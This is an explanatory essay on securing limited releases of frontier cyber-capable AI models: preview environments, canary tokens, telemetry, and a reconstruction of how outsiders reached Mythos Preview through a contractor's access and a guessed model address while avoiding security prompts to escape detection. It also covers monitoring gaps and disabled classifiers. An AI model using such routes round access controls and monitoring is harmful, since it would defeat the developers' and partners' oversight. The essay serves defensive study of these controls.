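# Separate preview infrastructure, canary tokens and telemetry for limited releases of frontier AI models

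## Limited releases, and what separation, canaries and telemetry mean

A limited release makes an AI model available only to selected organisations or verified people, while everyone else gets it later or never. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models this way in 2026, mainly because their newest systems had become very good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. A model that seems too dangerous for the public is still valuable to some users, but they usually work at other companies, on networks the developer does not run and with colleagues and contractors it has never met. These users reach the model over the internet, so anyone who gets hold of a bank security team's password can use the model as easily as the team can.

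The simplest approach is perimeter access control, in which the developer decides carefully who gets access and then largely trusts them. A more demanding design keeps the vetting and adds monitoring of what happens inside. The developer serves the model from a preview environment, with accounts, networks, keys, servers and logs separate from production (the systems that serve ordinary customers). The developer also plants canary tokens there (keys, files or addresses that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch) and collects far more telemetry than usual (records of who used the model, when and for what).

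Much of this is a proposal drawn from general security practice. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their 2026 releases, both described vetting and safeguards, and OpenAI also described monitoring. Neither mentioned planted tokens or a purpose-built environment. Either may still have used tokens, since a company that plants them has good reason not to disclose it.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini 4 Argon

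In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and decides each step based on the results of the previous one. OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because it was publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could not recall copies that other people had made.

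In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative to releasing a model's weights. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. It can then limit what users do, monitor them and revoke their access. The releases of 2026 are structured access for a small group of selected users.

Claude Mythos Preview came first, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it limited the release because the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw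 in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic wanted defenders to patch such flaws before other developers' models could find them too, and said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would get access once they met security requirements. A week later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company announced Fable 5, a model of the same class. Within days, a US government directive against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to take both Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 offline. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*,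 Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for broader release and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, so the public now has the model's capability in most fields. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, goes only to vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply.

On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less often in security work and can help analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered it to the highest tiers of the company's verification programme, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The company argued that a more permissive model needs a more restrictive deployment. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, contrasted OpenAI's plan to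 admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations. However, OpenAI's figures cover the whole programme, and most of its members get ordinary models with fewer interruptions.

According to OpenAI's announcement, it also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to test the model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI has since moved the restriction to later models. It released the successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, in limited preview on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In September, the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but keep the strongest security features for a small group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

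OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the US government requested the limited preview and that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with it. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), described roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to such a process as a long-term default, but it also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way that people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI opened the series to everyone on 9 July, and Notebookcheck treated the preliminary stage as complete.

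Google followed on 30 September with a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It went first to trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026). Google had launched that limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners on 2 September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The stated worry was misuse by hackers. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) quoted Google's view that capabilities at this level require "a phased approach". It added that the US government had early access and that Google would gather testers' feedback before going further. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, as announced in a second post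 also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

Sol and Argon were each in limited release for thirteen days, while the Mythos line has been limited to vetted organisations since its launch on 7 April. A separate network isn't worth building for a two-week release unless the next model will use it too, but an ongoing programme for a less guarded model can justify the expense.

The selection of firms has drawn criticism. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objected that one private company was deciding whose infrastructure gets defended first. They argued that fifty firms cannot replace specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems, and wanted structured access for such researchers. They also pointed out that the security company Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If that holds generally, withholding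 Mythos Preview improved safety less than the announcement implied. OpenAI's Fouad Matin also objected to the selection, telling Axios, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

Letting more people in would partly address this, but every new organisation adds keys that could be stolen and staff who need supervision. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security capabilities. A developer can vet fifty companies by hand, but at that larger scale it will almost certainly admit some bad actors and will need a way to detect them afterwards.

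### How a request reaches a hosted model

Suppose an engineer at an approved company wants the model to check some code. The engineer's program sends a message over the internet with a credential, usually an API key, which is a long secret string that the provider issued to the company. Anyone who has the key can use it, so unless the provider adds further checks, it cannot distinguish a thief's requests from the engineer's.

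The message goes to an address, and a model may have several. Anthropic listed four routes to Mythos Preview: its own Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock, the model ran in a single region, Northern Virginia, for organisations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Each extra route puts another company's systems between the developer and the user. OpenAI warned in April that on third-party platforms it may have less information about who the user is, what environment the request comes from and what the request is for.

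The message includes the model's name. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the names gpt-5.6-sol, gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.6-luna, and a reader who has seen two of them could probably guess the form of the third. A secret name is therefore weak protection. The provider's front server controls access by looking up the account behind the key and deciding whether that account may use the model.

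If access is allowed, the front server passes the prompt to the machines that hold the weights, which produce the answer piece by piece. The user receives only the text, not the weights. Other programs can inspect the answer on its way to the user. For Sol, OpenAI ran classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) while the model was writing. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause the output, have a larger model review the conversation, and withhold the answer if it broke the rules.

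Finally, the service writes a log entry. The entry records at least the account, time, model and amount of text, and may also include the prompt and answer, depending on retention rules that vary by customer and model. These logs are the basis of telemetry. They are more useful when many entries are read together, because a single request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. OpenAI gave this reason for account-level review during the Sol preview, saying that looking across conversations helps separate persistent malice from legitimate security work. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes block or delay honest users.

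Separation can apply to every stage of this path. In a full preview environment, the partner's key works only for the limited model, ordinary customers' keys don't work at that model's address, and the environment has its own servers and logs. A partial version might separate only the keys and logs. Sol's preview ran through two existing products, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so any separation it had was behind the same entry points that ordinary customers use.

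### Three things called a canary

The word "canary" comes from coal mining. Miners took canaries underground because the small, fast-breathing birds succumbed to dangerous gas before people did. The word has at least three meanings in computing, and all three appear in discussions of AI releases.

A canary release sends a new version of a program to a small share of traffic and compares the results with those from the rest. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 1% (0.20 × 0.05) instead of 20%, and the engineers can withdraw it before most users notice.

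A limited release differs from a canary release, though both start with a small group. Google's canary method needs that group to be representative of the whole, while a developer picks preview partners because they are not representative. Fifty vetted companies can show whether the model is useful and whether its safeguards get in the way of honest work, but their good behaviour is very weak evidence of what the general public would do with it.

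A canary token is a decoy that looks useful to an intruder, such as a password planted in a configuration file, and triggers an alarm when anyone uses it. No legitimate task requires the token, so even a single use deserves attention, which is rarely true of a single odd entry in an ordinary log.

A canary string marks test data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the test questions, and its scores on them are less reliable. From here on, "canary" alone means a canary token.

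### Five threats

A defence against one kind of misuse may not stop another, so it helps to list the threats before looking at the defences.

1. **An outsider using someone else's credential.** A person whom nobody approved gets in with a login that belongs to, say, a contractor, perhaps one issued for different work. This has happened: outsiders reached Mythos Preview without authorisation.
2. **A stolen partner key.** An attacker copies an approved company's API key from a laptop or a code repository and sends requests from elsewhere. The provider's records show the partner's name, and the partner may have no idea.
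3. **An approved user working outside the approved purpose.** A tester with permission to examine an employer's software points the model at a rival's. The credential, address and account are all in order, and only the content of the requests, or a pattern in them, can give the user away.
4. **Coordinated accounts collecting outputs for distillation.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many accounts each ask for a modest amount, and somebody pools the answers. Each account can look unremarkable by itself.
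5. **Theft of the weights.** The thief goes after the servers and copies the model itself, so the request path does not come into it. Afterwards the thief can run the model on private hardware, where the developer has no key to revoke and no log to read.

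## Access control at the perimeter, and how outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Perimeter access control is the usual way to run a limited release. It is the main defence against outsiders who borrow a login or steal a key, but it does much less to stop an approved user who misbehaves. Choosing companies carefully also achieves little if a contractor's key works for models that the contractor has no legitimate reason to use.

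### From application to revocation

The developer first chooses which organisations get access, either by inviting them, as Anthropic did for the launch of Mythos Preview, or by taking applications. In either case, it needs to know what each organisation wants the model for, because later limits depend on that. For example, a company that maintains a browser needs to run the model on the browser's code, but its marketing department probably doesn't need access.

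A developer that approves a company still doesn't know which employees will use the model. It can check each person's identity and job itself, or leave that to the company, which is cheaper but means accepting the standards of the least careful partner. Anthropic left the vetting of workers who rate and test its models to the vendors that employed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about a risk report that Anthropic published in August, says about 50,000 people had such access between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic concluded that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

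What the developer checks when it admits people also limits what it can do later. The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June came from the US Commerce Department and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as senators recounted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. If it had recorded nationality when it admitted people, it could have cut off only those the order covered, but it would have had to collect one more piece of sensitive information about everybody else.

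The developer then issues credentials and can limit what they do and how long they last. A key with a narrow scope works for one model and one project, perhaps up to a fixed amount of use. A key with a short lifetime expires after some hours or days, so a copy left on an old laptop soon stops working. Summer Fowler, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, recommended short-lived credentials for outside AI testing in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) recommended just-in-time access, where a person gets permission when a task requires it and loses it afterwards. However, a program running overnight has to renew a short-lived key without a human present, and a thief who captures the renewal mechanism can keep making new keys.

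Limiting a key's scope and lifetime reduces the damage if it is stolen, but a thief can still use it until it expires. To make that harder, the developer can tie the key to a device or a network. The server might accept a partner's key only from the partner's own network addresses, or only from a laptop with a chip holding a secret that cannot be copied out. The thief would then also need the laptop or access to the partner's network. This does not stop an employee from misusing the model on an approved device or network, and it is awkward for contractors who work from home for several clients.

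Anthropic uses controls of this kind to protect model weights and privileged staff accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (from the security blog rud.is, 2026) lists device authorisation, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and the rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations. The coverage of Project Glasswing contains no comparable list for partners' keys, so it is unknown whether Anthropic restricted those keys to particular devices or networks.

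Finally, the developer must be able to revoke access, for example when a project ends, an employee leaves or a key turns up in a public code repository. This is technically easy on a hosted model because the server can refuse the key. It is harder to find out that someone should lose access, since a vendor knows right away when a contractor leaves, but the developer may find out months later or never. Jeff Brown, another IANS faculty member, therefore wanted contractor departures and regular access reviews handled as rigorously in preview environments as in production. An expiry date ends access even if everybody forgets to revoke it. However, revoking access does not take back what the model has already written, such as a working exploit in an attacker's hands.

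### Fifty companies or thousands of people

Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber focused mainly on different steps of this process. Glasswing limited access mainly by choosing which organisations to admit, about fifty at launch. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

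A short list can still protect many people because a few companies and foundations maintain the software that most of the world runs. When one of them fixes a flaw in an operating system or browser, the fix also reaches people outside the programme. Mozilla reported that it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). With a short list, Anthropic can also know the person responsible at each partner and call them if something looks odd. Companies like Apple and JPMorganChase also have a lot to lose from an embarrassing breach. Anthropic used the list again in June, when it gave access to Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*).

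OpenAI's programme, planned for thousands of people, relies more on checking identities and sorting users into tiers. The best argument for this approach is that much vulnerable software belongs to people and organisations outside a list of fifty companies. Hospitals, water utilities and volunteers who maintain small but widely used libraries need to find their flaws too. Verification also ties each account to a named person, who can be held responsible for misuse. Since only the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a leaked login from a lower tier does less harm than a leaked key to Mythos Preview.

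An identity check establishes who someone is but not what they intend, and a verified person can still sell or lend the login. OpenAI has to expect some of this with thousands of members. Glasswing may have had a similar problem with less visibility. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. That was a guess, but a reasonable one for companies the size of Microsoft and Google. If he is right, the two programmes were much closer in headcount than "fifty" and "thousands" suggest, and OpenAI may have had the better record of who its users were.

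When a developer considers a new model really dangerous, starting with a few large maintainers seems the better choice, because their fixes spread quickly and the developer can watch a small group. The case weakens as other developers' models catch up, since attackers can then use comparable models while most defenders are still waiting for access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become more similar, with Anthropic widening its access list and OpenAI planning to reserve Astra's strongest security features for a few testers.

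### When the government approves the customers

The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol added another check, with the US administration approving the roughly twenty customers. A decent security argument for this is that a government may know that a foreign intelligence service owns part of an applicant or has already broken into its network, which a private developer has no good way to find out.

The drawbacks mostly concern fairness and accountability. Outsiders can't tell why one company is on the list and its competitor isn't, and an administration could use the list to reward its friends. The Senate Democrats who wrote in August complained that the administration's recent actions on model access raised serious concerns about process, transparency and strategic effect, and that Commerce had cited an undisclosed national security concern when it issued the June directive. They did not object to security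 restrictions as such.

Approving customers is also a coarse control. An official who approves a bank does not learn which of its employees holds the access key or whether someone has copied it. The approval also does not cover the contractors who have access to a developer's systems to help build and test the model. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through those contractors.

### The Mythos Preview incident

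On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but the account of how it got in and what it did afterwards depends much more on the person's word.

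A longer extract from Bloomberg's article, posted on Slashdot, describes how the group gained access. The person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg did not name, and had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software for that work. The person and the other users belonged to a private Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details developers have left exposed. A recent data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup that works with several leading developers, had revealed the format Anthropic used for the locations of its other models. The group used this format to make an educated guess at where Mythos Preview was, which proved correct, and used the contractor's access to use the model.

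*Mythos* (Kyars, 2026) recounts that Mercor had confirmed it was affected by a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a software package for connecting to AI models. The compromised package led to the breach at Mercor, and that breach helped people who had access through another supplier. Even perfect vetting of Anthropic's fifty partners would not have prevented this, because none of the Glasswing partners was involved.

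According to the source, the group tried to avoid detection by giving the model no cybersecurity tasks and using it for simple ones, such as building websites. The group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the company works with a small number of outside vendors who help with model development. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that people familiar with the matter said the activity took place on an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API.

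Anthropic's statement suggests that nobody took the weights or broke into the company's network. It doesn't address whether anyone misused the model's answers, which was the risk that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Someone could use the model to write an exploit for a hospital's software without harming Anthropic's systems.

### Guessed address, changed name or shared login

Within days, at least four accounts of how the outsiders got in were circulating. Tech Brew (2026) and The Next Web wrote that the group had guessed the model's web address. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Underhill that the users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Brown at IANS blamed a contractor, predictable addresses and "shared credentials". Tom's Hardware wrote that the contractor had broken in and then given colleagues access to the model.

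Most of these look like paraphrases of Bloomberg, and neither Fry nor Brown indicated any inside knowledge. Some are also compatible. On many APIs, every model has the same address and the request specifies which one to use, so a journalist could easily describe a changed model name as a guessed address. If several people in a Discord channel used one contractor's access, they in some sense shared a credential. The "colleagues" in Tom's Hardware are harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's text, which describes members of an online channel.

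The exact string the group used is still not public. Kyars looked for a credible source that disclosed the address or model name and found none. He thinks guessing was the less important part of the failure. A person who guesses a restricted address should still be refused access. Here the contractor's existing permissions apparently worked for a model outside the contractor's job, so Anthropic or the vendor had tied permission to the environment or the evaluation account rather than to particular models.

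This seems right, and it makes the disagreement between the versions less important than it looks. A server that checked every request against a list of accounts approved for Mythos Preview would have refused a request that used a guessed address, a changed name, or a borrowed login whose owner was not on the list. The check would have failed only if the contractor was supposed to be evaluating Mythos Preview, and then the group would have had little need to guess where the model was. An unguessable name would only have slowed the group down.

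### What Anthropic published in August

Anthropic does seem to have published a result, though not under the heading of the Discord story. Its risk report of 14 August describes an incident on the platforms that vendors use to collect human feedback. The Next Web summarises the incident as follows. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a handful of vendors' contractors had obtained an API key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. They had used the key on models that their work did not cover, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

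This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. The month, the contractors, the use of several models and the vendor environment all match, and rud.is also distinguishes that environment from the production API. The announcement on 7 April and Bloomberg's article on 21 April were two weeks apart. However, The Next Web, rud.is and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), all describe the August disclosure without connecting it to Bloomberg's story, and their summaries don't mention a Discord channel.

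If both versions describe the same incident, the August one corrects the April one on how the group got access. In April, Bloomberg's source described legitimate evaluation access and a good guess. In August, Anthropic described a key that contractors had obtained by exploiting a flaw in a platform. Both could be true, since the group may have needed the key to send requests and the guess to know which model to request, but they call for different repairs. If the contractor's own account had too much access, Anthropic had to restrict it. If the platform exposed a powerful key, Anthropic or the vendor also had to fix the platform and ask why a data-collection tool held a key that worked for Mythos Preview.

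The August version also bears on when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, citing a Bloomberg article from two days earlier. Anthropic had already told Bloomberg that it was investigating. If Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of the tip, the group had probably lost access by 23 April. The evidence supports regular use until about 21 April but does not establish whether it continued after that.

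From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use also turned off the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons on the same platforms, along with the recording of anything they would have flagged. Mythos Preview therefore ran without those blocks during its two weeks of exposure. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs of the API-key incident and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried most about distillation, which is a reasonable worry because distillation can consist entirely of harmless-looking requests.

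### How likely was a leak?

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen" and that each person added to the group made it more likely that someone who shouldn't have access would get it.

Assume that each person with access has a probability *p* of leaking it during some period, whether through carelessness, theft or malice, and that the leaks are independent of each other. One person keeps the access safe with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* people do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

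1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.025% over three months, or one person in 4,000. This figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. With 3,000 people, or sixty in each of fifty organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 53%. With 300 people, it is about 7%. So a large group can be more likely than not to leak even if almost everyone in it is reliable.

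Lengthening a preview raises the chance of a leak in nearly the same way as adding people. If the risk stays constant over time, a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of at least one leak in a year, but only about a 10% chance in thirteen days, the length of the Sol and Argon previews. A short preview can therefore use a weaker perimeter than the Mythos programme can.

The developer can also lower the risk from each person with access. To bring the three-month risk for 3,000 people down to 10%, it would have to cut *p* about sevenfold, from 0.025% to about 0.0035%. Short-lived keys tied to particular devices might reduce the risk of theft that much, but they would do little about an employee who lends a colleague an unlocked laptop.

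Some people are certainly more likely to leak access than others, and a developer can use that difference to reduce risk. Suppose thirty people work for a careless contractor and each has a 1% chance of leaking access. Together they create a 26% chance of a leak, about the same as 1,200 people at the rate assumed for everyone. Removing or retraining one such group could reduce the risk more than turning away twenty well-run companies. This fits the April leak, which came from the vendors' side and not, as far as anyone has reported, from the partner companies Lindner had in mind. At the assumed rate, the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms would have made a leak practically certain, but nobody has published how many of them could have reached Mythos Preview.

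The formula's assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. A flaw in a shared platform can expose the access of everyone who uses it, so that hundreds of people can leak on the same day. The formula treats this as hundreds of separate small risks, but the developer faces one larger risk with much worse consequences. The formula is therefore reasonable for lost laptops and copied passwords but poor for the kind of flaw that Anthropic described in August.

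A perimeter is still useful despite this incident. The Next Web judged that the incident undermined the logic of Glasswing without entirely defeating it, which is more accurate than Tech Brew's argument that measured rollouts don't work if the perimeter isn't secure. A few hobbyists building websites did not cancel the head start that Mozilla and others got. A leak to one capable attacker would have been much more serious, and because a developer can't rule that out, how quickly it would notice matters a great deal.

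### What the incident shows about detection

Jake Williams, also of the IANS faculty, took Anthropic's failure to notice the group as a further sign that the company was holding the model back more for lack of computing capacity than for security. If Mythos were as dangerous as the marketing implied, he said, "not having world class anomaly detection would be wildly irresponsible".

The factual half of this has held up fairly well. Williams was commenting on press reports in April, before Anthropic had given any details. If the August account describes the same incident, an outside tip alerted the company after about two weeks of exposure. That tip could have been Bloomberg's request for comment, but no public account identifies it. The inference about motives is weaker, because companies often protect valuable things badly, and one that had secured its weights and main API could have overlooked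 a vendor's platform. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its February assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

The failure was in monitoring the logs, where a person or program should have noticed that a contractor was using the wrong model. Anthropic had at least some logs, because it reviewed them afterwards, and its response was not slow if the 90-minute figure is accurate.

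The case is also little evidence of whether Anthropic would have caught a real attack. The group deliberately avoided cybersecurity prompts, and a classifier that looks for exploits would probably not flag a simple website. Requests for exploits would have been much easier for such a classifier to detect, but the public accounts do not establish whether any cybersecurity classifier was running on that route. The group could have been detected from the account it used, because a contractor with one assigned task was calling an unreleased model that had nothing to do with that task. A program with a list of which accounts were supposed to use which models could have spotted this without reading any prompts. Fowler gave IANS readers similar advice, calling for logs that record "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why".

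Daring Fireball asked why, if a Discord group could get in, anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached the model. Neither offered evidence of another intrusion, and a hobbyist's use of a contractor's login does not prove that foreign spies also had access. But Anthropic's log review is reassuring only about the route it covered. An attacker with a key stolen from one of the fifty partners would have come in by a different route, under the partner's name, and, unlike the Discord group, would have had no reason to demonstrate the access to Bloomberg.

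## Building a preview environment apart from production

Serving a limited-release model apart from production mainly helps by limiting how far mistakes and break-ins spread. If an attacker steals an ordinary customer's key, or an engineer gives a whole department too many permissions, the restricted model stays out of reach. But the company has to pay for and maintain a second set of systems.

For a plan, a builder has to rely mostly on general cloud-security practice and on the details that Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have documented.

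### What to separate

A cloud account holds the machines, storage and networks that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon. Programs in one account normally can't access anything in another, so an overly broad permission in production doesn't extend to the preview account. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* recommends this boundary between workloads of different sensitivity and rates the risk of going without it as high. Each account can also have its own quotas and request limits, according to AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment*, so a partner's runaway program can't use up production's allowance. However, someone has to maintain separate permissions, alerts and updates for every account.

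Separating a preview environment from production protects little if its login system is weak or its permissions reach into production. In late November 2023, a Russian intelligence agency tried a few passwords against many Microsoft accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test environment, and Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that it did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The account's permissions reached into the company's main systems. The attackers used them to read the email of some senior leaders and security and legal staff, according to the company's statement in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024).

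A separate login system for the preview keeps an attacker who takes over the main one from getting the model too. But staff then have to close two accounts whenever an employee leaves, and the Microsoft case suggests that the less used system gets less attention. A reasonable compromise is to keep the company's login system for employees, so that closing one account ends all their access, and to require a separate permission and a hardware security key for the preview. Partners can have logins that work only for the preview.

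Preview and production should each reject the other's keys. A key leaked by an ordinary customer then can't be used to reach the restricted model, though partners have to store and renew a second set. How long a credential lasts also matters, and the clouds that offered Mythos Preview differed on this. For this model, Microsoft's Foundry platform accepted only tokens from the company's login system, Entra ID, and not API keys. These tokens typically expire after an hour, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives instructions for using the model on Amazon Bedrock that include generating a long-term API key, which a thief could use for much longer.

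If the model has its own network, its servers can accept connections only from partners' addresses and a few administrative machines. An attacker who has taken over a program elsewhere in the company then can't send the model a request. Partners need a private connection for this. A large bank sets up such connections routinely, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source library might not be able to.

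The model registry is the list that serving software uses to find a model's weights and machines by name. If preview and production share a registry, one wrong entry can send ordinary customers' requests to the restricted model, and any employee who can read the list learns what the company is about to release. A separate preview registry prevents both problems, but engineers then have to copy updates between the two lists, which can become inconsistent.

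The weights need the most care. The builder could copy them into the preview account, or keep one stored copy in a closely guarded account and let only the preview servers read it. HKU SPACE's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes Amazon customers who face the same choice because their research teams keep model weights in one account and a hosting team needs to read them from another. Sharing one stored copy avoids creating a second, but attackers could target the permission between the accounts, and every server still has to load the weights into memory to run the model.

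On shared servers, a caching or routing bug could send one customer's text to another, and the staff who maintain production can also reach the restricted model. Separate servers remove most of that risk, but they are expensive, and many of them stand idle when partners are not working.

Inside the environment, each partner should have its own tenancy, a compartment with separate accounts, keys, uploaded files and history. This is especially important for a cybersecurity model, because partners upload private source code and the model reports unfixed flaws in it. A single shared store could hold unpatched vulnerabilities from every company in the programme. With separate tenancies, an attacker who gets into one finds only that partner's flaws, and the developer can close that tenancy without disturbing the others. However, two hundred tenancies are too many to set up by hand, so setup has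 to be automated, and a mistake in the automation could affect all of them.

The logs belong in an account where the preview servers can add entries but can't change or delete them. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over a server can erase the evidence. Cloud Posse's *AWS Multi-Account* includes a log archive among the usual accounts, with others for security tools, networking and individual workloads. The extra storage and permissions take little money or effort to set up, but deciding who may read the logs is harder.

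A preview environment needs production-level protection because it contains partners' real data from the first request. In IT Brew's *When a test platform fails*, the security specialist Rob Forbes recalled a retailer that had connected a test platform to its production databases, so that changes in one spread to the other. In a survey of 250 organisations cited in the article, 86% allowed exceptions to their data rules outside production. John Pettit, chief technology officer of the consultancy Promevo, recommends giving any test system that contains company data the same protection as production.

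### Three levels of separation

In practice, a builder will probably choose one of three packages.

| Level | What is separate | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flag on shared production | Only the list of accounts that may use the model | One wrong setting, or a break-in to production, can expose the model | Very little |
| Separate account with its own keys and network | Account, keys, network, registry and logs | Thieves can steal preview keys, and attackers can exploit flaws in the cloud provider's systems | Set-up, maintenance and slower updates |
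| Dedicated hardware | All of this, plus machines that run nothing else | Thieves can steal preview keys, and approved users can misuse the model | Idle machines |

A permission flag is a setting that the front server reads before passing on a request. Companies use such flags routinely. For example, Microsoft leaves some preview models off by default in its online services, and a customer's administrator can switch them on for chosen users or groups. A developer can use a flag to open a preview on the day it picks its partners, and a carefully tested flag is probably enough for a preview as short as Sol's or Argon's.

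A separate account suits a longer programme. It protects the model from stolen production keys and from most mistakes by staff who don't work on the preview. It also makes the logs easier to interpret, because every request should come from a short list of partners.

Dedicated hardware adds less protection against the kind of intrusion that has happened. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview had working access, which they could have used on dedicated machines too. The extra cost makes more sense if the developer fears a state attacker who could break through the cloud provider's isolation, or if partners will keep the machines busy. On Bedrock, AWS offered Mythos Preview only in its standard pay-per-use tier, with no option to reserve dedicated throughput for a fixed term. Customers therefore couldn't buy this level of separation there, though one can't tell from the service tier which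 machines AWS itself used.

### Model names and refusals
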